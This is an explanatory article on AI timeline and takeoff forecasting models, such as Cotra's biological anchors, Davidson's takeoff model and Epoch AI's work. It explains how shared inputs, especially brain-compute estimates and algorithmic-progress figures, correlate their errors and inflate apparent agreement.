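# Reuse of a few published estimates as inputs across AI forecasting models

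## How AI forecasting models are assembled from published numbers

AI forecasting models calculate estimates of when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. A timeline model gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for an AI milestone, such as the first system that can do every cognitive task a human professional can. A takeoff model describes how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of AI research. Several published models do both.

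When researchers built these models, nobody had trained a system that does all human cognitive work, so nobody could measure how much computation it takes. The researchers instead used published estimates, some about the human brain and others about past trends in chips and algorithms. They have been fairly open about how uncertain the results are. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the starting point for much of the later work, came with a warning that many of its inputs "aren't pinned down well". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

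### The common skeleton

Nearly all of these models measure the distance to the milestone in computation. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation (roughly, a single addition or multiplication), and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. The quantities run to thirty or forty digits, so forecasters work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split her forecast into two questions, according to a 2022 guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The first was how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, using 2020 algorithms. The second was when a developer could afford that much computation. Cotra estimated the amount needed, called the training requirement, using biological anchors, which are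 guesses that start from a biological quantity such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood.

Affordability depends on three trends: spending on the largest training runs, the computation per second that a dollar of hardware buys (price-performance), and the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance (algorithmic progress). Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) explained the forecast date as the point when AI labs can afford the training. It estimated that the training would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time of writing, far more than all the wealth in the world.

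Forecasters usually fold the three trends into one quantity, effective compute: physical training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If the algorithms of 2025 get ten times as much out of each FLOP as those of 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson wrote the effective compute of the largest training run as software quality, times FLOP per dollar, times dollars spent. Because the three factors multiply, their growth in OOMs simply adds up, and the whole forecast reduces to one fraction:

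years = log₁₀(requirement / present effective compute) / (OOMs gained per year)

If a milestone requires 10³⁴ FLOP and the largest training run so far amounts to 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap is 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If spending adds 0.4 OOMs a year, price-performance 0.1 and algorithmic progress 0.3, the gap closes by 0.8 OOMs a year, and the milestone is 8 / 0.8 = 10 years away.

An error in the requirement shifts the date by the same amount however far off the milestone is, but an error in a growth rate has a larger effect over longer distances. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the date slips by 1.25 years. If algorithmic progress adds 0.5 OOMs a year instead of 0.3, the wait in the example falls by 2 years, from 10 to 8. Over a distance of 16 OOMs, it would fall by 4 years.

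In Cotra's 2020 model, the choice of anchor mattered more than the growth trends. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, and spending doubles every two years after 2025. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so the three trends add up to roughly 0.4 OOMs a year until they reach the caps she set. The central values of her anchors range from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a difference of 13 OOMs, or more than thirty years of progress at 0.4 OOMs a year.

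Some later builders kept the fraction but estimated its numerator differently. Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) uses scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size, data and training computation. *Now THIS is forecasting*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, explains the method. It estimates how much scientific text a judge must read to tell the AI's writing from a human scientist's. Once that amount exceeds roughly the length of a scientific paper, the AI counts as competent at science, and the computation needed to reach that point is taken as an upper bound on the training requirement. The calculation uses no estimate of the brain, but it still depends on judgements about how long the passage must be and how much slower the human judge is than a perfect reasoner. Epoch AI presents the output as what a well-informed extrapolation predicts,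 and says it is not the builders' all-things-considered view.

The AI Futures Model, described in the 2025 write-up above, bases its requirement for full automation of coding on measured time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. The model's builders extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the length they think full automation requires.

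### Feedback and ranges

The fraction uses fixed growth rates, but in a takeoff model they rise as AI improves. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) describes two large changes he made to Cotra's framework to model this rise. He made progress in hardware and algorithms depend on research spending, and he let AI take over part of the research before it can do all of it.

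For the dependence on spending, Davidson used a standard type of equation from growth economics. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links AI development to the wider economy, has a version of it:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (efficiency)^−φ × (research spending)^λ

Here θ is a scaling constant. A positive φ means further gains get harder to find as efficiency rises, and a λ below 1 means doubling the research budget less than doubles the pace of progress. On a steady path, efficiency grows λ/φ times as fast as spending. Davidson's fit for software gives a ratio of 1.25, so if cumulative research spending grows by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by about 31% a year, doubling every 2.2 years.

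Automation then adds AI labour to the research input. In Davidson's simplified example, AI automates half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour, and output doubles if AI keeps pace on its own half. If AI does far more work on its half, output could rise by up to another factor of four before the remaining human tasks limit it. Research therefore speeds up by two to eight times. Faster research yields more effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks and speed up research further.

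Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%. His best guess is that 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute separate the two. At a constant 0.5 OOMs a year, closing that gap would take 8 years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks but no AI labour gives about 12 years, and adding AI labour shortens that to about 5.

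Because the inputs are uncertain, builders often give each one a range. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from those ranges, and the spread of results becomes the forecast. Davidson's simulation gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median is shorter than the 5 years of the single best-guess run partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. If AI that does everything takes little compute to train, the gap below it can't be wide, and the typical gap shrinks to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

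A wide spread of results accounts only for errors that fall inside the stated input ranges. If the true value of an input lies outside its range, the model will never sample it, however many times it runs, and neither will a second model that uses the same range.

### Six models

The table lists the models discussed most often below. AI 2027, in the fifth row, is a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress published with its own timeline model. A "superhuman coder" is an AI that would do the same work for a leading AI company as a staff of its best programmers, if there were thirty copies of each programmer and every copy worked thirty times as fast.

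| Model | Author | Published | Milestone | Median or central forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors report | Cotra | September 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052, rounded to 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | January 2023 | AI that could do all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| Direct Approach | Epoch AI | 2023 | Transformative AI | 2033 |
| *GATE* | Epoch AI | March 2025 | AI that could do all tasks in the economy | 2034 |
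| AI 2027 timeline model | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 |
| AI Futures Model | AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Superhuman coder | End of 2031 |

The dates in the last column are for different milestones. A superhuman coder could arrive years before an AI that does everything, so the bottom two rows are not simply more optimistic than the rows above. The dates are also less exact than they look. For the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's report gives 2043, the online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, and the AI Futures Model's builders quote 2040 for Davidson's own settings.

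### What two models can share

Davidson's median is 2043, ten years earlier than the date his report gives for Cotra's model, although both use the same probability distribution for the training requirement. He attributes about six years of the difference to the speed-up from early AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending. Models can therefore produce very different forecasts even when they have a shared input. A shared input is a number, or the dataset behind it, that two or more models take from the same source. Models that cite no sources in common can also be wrong together. Two invented models, A and B, illustrate four ways this can happen.

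Two forecasting models may share an input even if they cite different sources. For example, model A might take a training requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP from a 2021 report, while model B takes the same figure from a 2024 review article that copied it from that report. If the true requirement is 10³² FLOP, both models are off by three orders of magnitude. If compute grows by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, both forecast dates are almost four years too late. Real cases are often easier to spot. *GATE*, for instance, credits Cotra for its default requirement of about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

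Two forecasting models may rely on the same dataset even when they use different numbers. Suppose model A uses one research group's published estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, and model B uses another group's estimate of twelve months. Both groups fitted their curves to the same spreadsheet of published AI systems, so the rough agreement between their figures is not independent confirmation. The spreadsheet leaves out every system whose developer kept the details private. Any bias from that omission enters both models, and a reader who checks only the citations will not find it.

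Two forecasting models can share equations even when all their data are separate. For example, model A's builders might interview engineers while model B's collect chip prices and company accounts, but both teams assume that the milestone arrives when effective compute crosses a threshold. If a shortage of training data holds AI back instead, both forecasts will be too early. The AI 2027 model's equations implied that software gains never get harder to find, an assumption its builders later said they had not noticed making. Anyone who borrowed those equations would have repeated the error, even if they had measured every input afresh. The builders' median forecast moved by five years between April and December 2025. About two of those years came from fixing the error and lowering estimates of how much early AI speeds up research, while only about one came from new parameter values.

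Much of the structure these models share is deliberate. In a review posted beneath Cotra's draft, a reader argued that everyone's timelines should be variations on her model, rather than people averaging her result with those of other methods. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but it leaves fewer separate models to compare.

Finally, the same person may choose the values for both models. An analyst might set the ranges for A from papers on chips and, a year later, the ranges for B from papers on software. If she believes that fast trends usually slow down and adjusts both sets of ranges to fit, her belief affects both results even though the evidence differs. The choice of person can change the forecast. With values from Eli Lifland, one of its builders, the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding, while Daniel Kokotajlo's values gave 2029.

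The group of people building these models is also small. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran its simulations. It published *GATE* two years later. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson thanks Cotra, Lifland, Kokotajlo and several Epoch AI researchers for feedback. Commenting on a draft is a much weaker link than choosing its inputs, and it may well have removed errors, but these people had read one another's numbers before settling on their own.

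The Direct Approach and *GATE* have central dates of 2033 and 2034. They derive the training requirement in different ways, which is a good reason to treat them as separate evidence, but they come from one institute and both draw on the same study of algorithmic progress in image recognition. Together they therefore seem to be worth more than one independent forecast but less than two. The effective number of models is the number of fully independent models that would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. For the six models in the table, it is presumably between one and six. The higher it is, the more their agreement adds to the evidence from any one of them.

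## What statistics says about agreement between models that share inputs

The effective number of models depends on how much of their error they have in common. A model's error is the gap between its forecast date and the true date, and it has two parts. The shared part, s, comes from the inputs and equations that all the models use, and is the same for every one of them. The private part, pᵢ, belongs to model i alone:

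eᵢ = s + pᵢ

Suppose all the models are equally accurate, so each model's error has the same variance, σ². (Variance is the average squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the size of a typical error.) Let ρ be the fraction of that variance that comes from the shared part, s. The shared part then has variance ρσ², and each private part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². If the private parts are uncorrelated with one another and with s, ρ is also the correlation between any two models' errors.

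If someone averages n forecasts, the shared error stays in the average at full size, because every forecast contains it. The private errors partly cancel, and their variance falls by a factor of n:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

Fully independent models have no shared part, so the average of k of them has variance σ²/k. The effective number is the k that makes the two variances equal:

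effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many models someone adds, the shared error remains, so the effective number can never rise above 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number, 5 models | Effective number, 20 models | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and fifteen more raise that only to 1.9.

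Research in decision analysis shows that a set of sources with related errors carries only as much information as a smaller set of independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed this in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper limits "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) used a formula to work out how much one more correlated expert adds to a panel, and wrote that it is usually very little. The version of this result that assumes equal accuracy and equal correlation is only a rough guide for real timeline models, which meet neither assumption.

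### Where the correlation comes from

Experts in many fields agree closely. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. It also describes a study by Ashton in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were also correlated at 0.60, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. The true number may well be higher, because only correlation between errors reduces it, and good forecasters agree partly because their forecasts are close to the actual outcome.

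Broomell and Budescu explain such correlations by treating each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available evidence plus random noise. Their formula implies that experts can weight the evidence quite differently and still reach similar conclusions. Suppose two forecasters use the same two uncorrelated pieces of evidence, with no random noise. If one gives two thirds of the weight to the first piece and the other gives two thirds to the second, their conclusions still have a correlation of 0.8. If the two pieces of evidence have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the conclusions rises to 0.93.

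Random noise lowers the correlation between experts, so a low correlation is not good in itself. If a model builder picked a growth rate at random, the input would be independent, but the model would be worse.

Counting the citations that two models share is also a poor way to estimate ρ, because some inputs contribute far more to the error than others. Suppose uncertainty about the training requirement gives a forecast a typical error of 8 years, and uncertainty about everything else gives a typical error of 6. The variances are 64 and 36, which add up to 100. Two models that share only the requirement then have a correlation of 0.64, while two that share every input except the requirement have a correlation of 0.36, despite having many more sources in common.

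### Why close agreement can hide a large error

When one model's error is subtracted from another's, the shared part drops out:

e₁ − e₂ = (s + p₁) − (s + p₂) = p₁ − p₂

When models share inputs, the spread between their forecasts reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose five models each have a typical error of 10 years, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8. Their forecasts will typically lie about 4.5 years from their common centre. A reader who assumed the errors were independent would divide 4.5 by the square root of five and conclude that the average is accurate to within about 2 years, when its typical error is 9.2 years.

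When forecasts can be checked often, researchers can estimate ρ, the correlation between models' errors, by comparing many past errors. Climate scientists have measured the effective number of independent models among their own. Each AI milestone arrives only once, so timeline forecasters have almost no past errors to compare. The best remaining evidence about ρ is the sources of the models' inputs.

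An example using the fraction from the previous section shows how large the hidden part can be. Three teams estimate, from separate evidence, that effective compute must still grow by 10, 11 and 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). All three assume that physical compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, and all use the same published estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, roughly what Cotra assumed. That factor is 0.11 OOMs, so the teams have effective compute growing by 0.61 OOMs a year. If algorithms in fact improve by a factor of 3 a year, or 0.48 OOMs, effective compute grows by 0.98 OOMs a year.

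| Gap | Years to the milestone at 1.3x a year | Years to the milestone at 3x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 OOMs | 16.3 | 10.2 |
| 11 OOMs | 17.9 | 11.3 |
| 12 OOMs | 19.5 | 12.3 |

With the lower figure, the three forecasts fall within about 3 years of each other, and a reader might reasonably take 16 to 20 years as the plausible range. Correcting the figure moves each forecast by 6 to 7 years, about twice the spread, and puts all three outside that range. A fourth team with a gap of 11.5 OOMs and the same figure for algorithms would have made the wrong range look better supported. The numbers here are only illustrative, but several real models did share a figure for algorithmic progress that proved too low.

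The agreement in years also hides a hundredfold difference between the first and third teams' estimates of how much computation the milestone needs. With growth of 0.61 OOMs a year, that difference separates their dates by a little over 3 years, and with growth of 0.98 OOMs, by about 2. Faster assumed growth brings the dates closer together, even if the teams have learned nothing new about the requirement.

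### The debate over robustness

Biologists and philosophers have argued about a similar problem since 1966, when the population biologist Richard Levins defended studying one phenomenon with several simplified models. Every such model contains false assumptions, but he argued that if models with different false assumptions all give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those assumptions. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call a result robust if it holds across models that differ in this way.

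Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example from ecology. The simplest model of predators and prey has two main results. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles, and a pesticide that harms both species leaves the prey better off relative to the predators. The second result follows from the average ratio of predators to prey, which is

ratio = rb / m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. If a modeller adds a limit on how many prey the habitat can feed, the endless cycles disappear but the pesticide result survives. It also survives a limit on how much each predator can eat. The cycles were a product of the simplifications, and the pesticide result was not.

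Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models are independent. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives the basic arithmetic. If each of m independent ways of deriving a result has a probability p of failing, the probability that they all fail is pᵐ. With three derivations and a 10% chance of failure in each, that is 0.1%. But if all three rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they fail whenever it is false, the probability that they all fail is at least 10%.

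Wimsatt called agreement that only looks independent "illusory robustness", and his main example came from evolutionary biology. Group selection is natural selection between whole groups of organisms rather than between individuals. By the late 1970s biologists had published a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that it would rarely matter in nature. Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory and found it strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. When he went back to the twelve models, he found five recurring simplifying assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The assumptions were biologically wrong, and each one alone made group selection look weaker.

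Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection and others sceptical, so a shared preference for one answer can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blamed the modellers' shared habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals. This is probably the closest precedent for the worry about AI timelines. The biologists shared a way of setting up the problem, which a check of their numerical inputs would have missed. The models were examined more closely only after an experiment prompted it.

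In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the whole method of treating agreement between models as evidence that a result is true. As Weisberg describes their argument, what the agreement shows depends on what the modeller knows. If the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true, a result that all of them imply must be true. If every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the agreement proves nothing about the world. False models can agree because of something they have in common, so it matters whether the models are independent. The first case doesn't apply to AI forecasters, because nobody knows that any one timeline model is right.

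Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that models are usually part true and part false, and that we compare them to find out which part produces the result. Suppose the models share a core set of assumptions, C, and differ in their other assumptions, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies the result when combined with either V₁ or V₂, then the result holds whichever of the two is correct. If the variable assumptions cover every reasonable possibility, the result follows from C alone. Agreement between the models is therefore good grounds for believing that the result is true if C is true. It does not show whether C is true, which Levins expected to be settled by observation.

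In the example of the three teams, the shared core is the growth rate of 0.61 OOMs a year and the assumption that the milestone arrives once effective compute reaches a threshold. The teams differ in the size of the gap. Their agreement supports the conditional statement that if effective compute grows at that rate and the gap is between 10 and 12 OOMs, the milestone is 16 to 20 years away. This is useful to know, but it gives no evidence about the growth rate. Weisberg took a similar view of robustness in general. Scientists can use the method to find conditional statements worth believing, but to apply one they must still show that the shared structure exists in the real system and that nothing else interferes.

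Kuorikoski and colleagues argued in 2010 that models with a shared core can still be independent in the relevant sense if their false simplifications are unrelated, so that an error caused by one gives no reason to expect the same error from another. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, rejected this and contrasted models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the scales have no fault in common and each one responds to the weight. A model's result follows from its assumptions, not from measuring the thing it describes. Once someone learns that one model gives a certain result, she has more reason to expect it from a second model with the same core, even if she already knows that the result is true. The two results are therefore not independent in the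 way the 2010 argument requires.

A more recent account, by Schupbach, does not rely on independence. It holds that a new observation of a result supports a hypothesis if it rules out a rival explanation for the earlier observations. Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, and one possible explanation was that the pollen moved itself because it was alive. Later experimenters saw inorganic particles jiggle in the same way, which ruled out that explanation and supported Einstein's, that colliding molecules cause the motion.

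Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for experiments like these but doubts that it extends to many comparisons between models. She imagines a detective with a room full of possible witnesses who have all committed to giving the same answer, whether or not they saw the murder. Once the first has named a suspect, there is no point in questioning the second. In another room, at most one person saw the murder and nobody has colluded. Agreement helps in this room because the more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the real witness is among them. Timeline models that take their growth rate from one source are like the first room with respect to that rate. If their builders estimated the training requirement separately, the models are more like the second room on that requirement, though the room may contain no witness.

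Even with these doubts, Schupbach's idea suggests judging any new timeline model by which explanation of the existing agreement it could rule out. The three teams may agree because they all used the figure of 1.3 times a year. A fourth model that uses the same figure can't rule that out, but one that uses a new measurement of algorithmic progress can. Even that model wouldn't address the suspicion that effective compute is the wrong quantity to track, which would require a forecast that doesn't rely on effective compute.

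### The charge that timeline models share a frame

In 2025 a commenter on the forum LessWrong made this second, broader charge against AI timeline models, in response to *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a post answering a physicist's criticisms of the AI 2027 model. The commenter wrote that most serious forecasting since Cotra's report had become more sophisticated but kept her focus on computing power. Confidence in the forecasts might therefore be "artificially inflated by the appearance of convergence", when the models agreed only because they shared assumptions about which variables matter. The commenter did not argue that compute-based models are wrong, but proposed building perhaps five simple models, each from a different field, such as economics, physics, artificial life or the long-run history of civilisations.

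The commenter's charge is partly right. Most of the models in the previous section's table assume that a milestone arrives when effective compute reaches some level, so their agreement can't be evidence for that assumption. But the commenter didn't estimate how much of the agreement comes from sharing it. Models that share the assumption can also disagree widely, with Cotra's giving 2052 and the Direct Approach giving 2033.

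Another comment in the same thread gives a clearer example of an equation that largely determines the answer. One version of the AI 2027 model assumes that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and 3.65, and the infinite series adds up to 45 months. On this assumption, AI reaches every time horizon within 45 months, wherever it starts. Suppose two teams use this equation with the same target but disagree by a factor of 16 about the present time horizon, so that one needs ten doublings and the other fourteen. Their forecasts are about 29.3 and 34.7 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the forecasts would be 45 and 63 months. The equation therefore reduces the gap from 18 months to about 5, and a reader who saw only the two forecasts might attribute the agreement to the measurements.

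Model builders can reply that it is rational to share the best available estimate, because choosing a less accurate figure for algorithmic progress for the sake of variety would only add error. The LessWrong post defends AI 2027 on related grounds, arguing that most rival claims about the future of AI would fare worse under the same scrutiny and that no critic has offered a better attempt. These are good defences of each builder and of each forecast taken singly, but they don't help a reader who treats the number of forecasts as a measure of the evidence. If five builders all sensibly choose the same figure, the reader still has only one estimate of algorithmic progress.

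Sharing an input does no harm if the input is correct, but agreement between the models is not evidence that it is. The formula for the effective number concerns errors, and an input with no error adds nothing to the shared part. If algorithms really do improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, the three teams' agreement on 16 to 20 years is as good as their separate estimates of the gap. But the models would agree equally well if that figure were wrong, so a reader who was 70% confident in it before seeing the forecasts should still be 70% confident afterwards. Any further confidence has to come from the evidence behind the figure.

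The strongest reply seems to be that shared inputs make it easier to see how differences in model structure affect forecasts. Davidson could break down the ten-year difference between his median and Cotra's because he had kept her distribution for the training requirement. If he had changed the requirement too, separating the effects would have been much harder. The comparison helps explain the difference between the two dates, but an error in the shared requirement would shift both. Model builders could run each model twice, once with shared inputs to compare structures and once with their own estimates to reduce the risk of a shared error.

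The commenter's remedy has some support in statistics. Broomell and Budescu restate a 1978 result by Hogarth that adding an expert who lowers a group's average correlation can be worth more than adding one who is individually more accurate. In the earlier example, five models with typical errors of 10 years and a correlation of 0.8 have an average with a typical error of 9.2 years. Adding a similar sixth model lowers that only to 9.1. Adding instead a cruder model that has a typical error of 14 years but shares no error with the others lowers it to 7.7, if the forecaster weights the model properly.

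The extra model helps little if it is too crude. With a typical error of 40 years, it lowers the figure only to 8.9. A forecast based on the history of civilisations or the physics of energy use could easily be that imprecise. It might also not be independent, if the person who builds it already has a date in mind from the compute-based models.

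## Tracing the brain-based estimates through successive models

Forecasters have predicted the date of human-level AI from the brain's computing power since at least the 1980s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits the method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. All three estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and worked out when computers would perform as many. In 1988, Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

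Comparing hardware with a brain leaves out what it takes to create the software. Moravec and Kurzweil knew this and argued separately that the software would follow. In machine learning, developers create software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it afterward. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. By his central estimate, ten graphics chips costing about $10,000 each already had the computing power of a human brain in 2020. Forecasters could therefore no longer rely on the date when hardware would match the brain, and needed an estimate of the computation required for training instead. Cotra built hers on Carlsmith's figure, and Davidson and Epoch AI later built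 theirs on hers.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Joseph Carlsmith and Cotra worked on their reports at Open Philanthropy at the same time. Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation in FLOP/s mainly because Cotra's framework needed that unit. Both projects grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation.

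Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs one to fifty FLOPs to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total for the whole brain is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this range plausible, and his central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

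The functional method starts from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec had done this with the retina. Carlsmith gave the results less weight because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper bound on its computation. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith thought matching the brain was unlikely to take more FLOP/s than limits of this kind allow. He also mentioned a communication method, based on how much information moves around the brain, but had not checked its estimates.

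These methods have fairly separate inputs. The mechanistic estimate depends on synapse counts and firing rates, and the limit method uses neither. But their agreement adds little support for 10¹⁵ in particular, because a ceiling near 10²² is just as consistent with 10¹⁸. The central figure depends mostly on the synapse arithmetic. Carlsmith also warned that the way he found his experts may have favoured those sympathetic to low estimates, which could bias the methods in the same direction.

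Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to match human performance. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%. His methods don't identify the minimum, since a machine may do a task with less computation than a brain uses. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reuses his work, similarly treating the brain's computation as an upper bound, and argues for modest reductions to the mechanistic estimate. Cotra instead made 10¹⁵ the centre of a probability distribution for the brain's computation and adjusted upwards from there.

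### How Cotra derived the training requirement

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, puts most of her weight on anchors that treat the future AI as a neural network of roughly brain size. For these she uses the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the AI performs per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. H is the effective horizon, or how many subjective seconds the AI must run before it gets feedback on how well it did. P is the number of parameters, the values a network learns in training. K and α describe how many training examples a network of a given size needs. Cotra estimated both from existing networks and put α at about 0.8.

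Cotra estimated F at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s by multiplying Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ by ten, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain.

To get P, she estimated how many FLOPs per second an AI would perform for each parameter. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter each time they process an input, and she expected an AI running at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. She based that rate on human reading speed (about 4 words a second), reaction times, and Carlsmith's figures for how often synapses fire. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOPs per parameter per second. She chose about 30, and dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

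Cotra noted that this parameter count is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The match is weak evidence for the estimate. Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate and the FLOP per signal to get FLOP/s, and Cotra divided FLOP/s by similar values to get parameters. The result is close to the number of synapses mostly because the division undoes the earlier multiplication.

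With the shortest horizons, H has a median of about 32 seconds, so each training example takes 10¹⁶ × 32, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, FLOP. Cotra's median for the whole training run is 10³¹ FLOP, which corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ examples, or roughly one for every ten parameters.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. An AI that learns mainly by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once. But if it must learn how to master unfamiliar skills over months, as evolution may have shaped people to do, a single example could take months of experience. She illustrated the range with skills that last from one second to 32 years, each type ten times as long as the one before. Suppose 80% of the training data goes to the shortest skills, 80% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon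 is then 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. According to Karnofsky, technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought Cotra had overestimated how much training the important tasks would require.

Her remaining anchors use the brain figure differently or not at all. For the genome anchor she kept F at 10¹⁶ and assumed horizons of 1 to 32 years, but set P to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes, which then built large brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that compact, but thought the genome might indicate how much of the training must involve long horizons.

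For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this about a thousandfold, a factor she described as somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that AI systems need far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. Cotra also removed most of the probability from requirements low enough for companies to have met already, since nobody had trained a transformative AI. This moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

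The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what she assumed for a tiny worm. These figures give a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The table lists her medians and weights. The last column shows what her formulas give if Carlsmith's figure is ten times too low.

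| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Rise in the requirement if the brain figure is ten times too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | about 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | about 100 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | about 10 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | about 100 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | about 100 times |
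| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | little or none |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% | not applicable |

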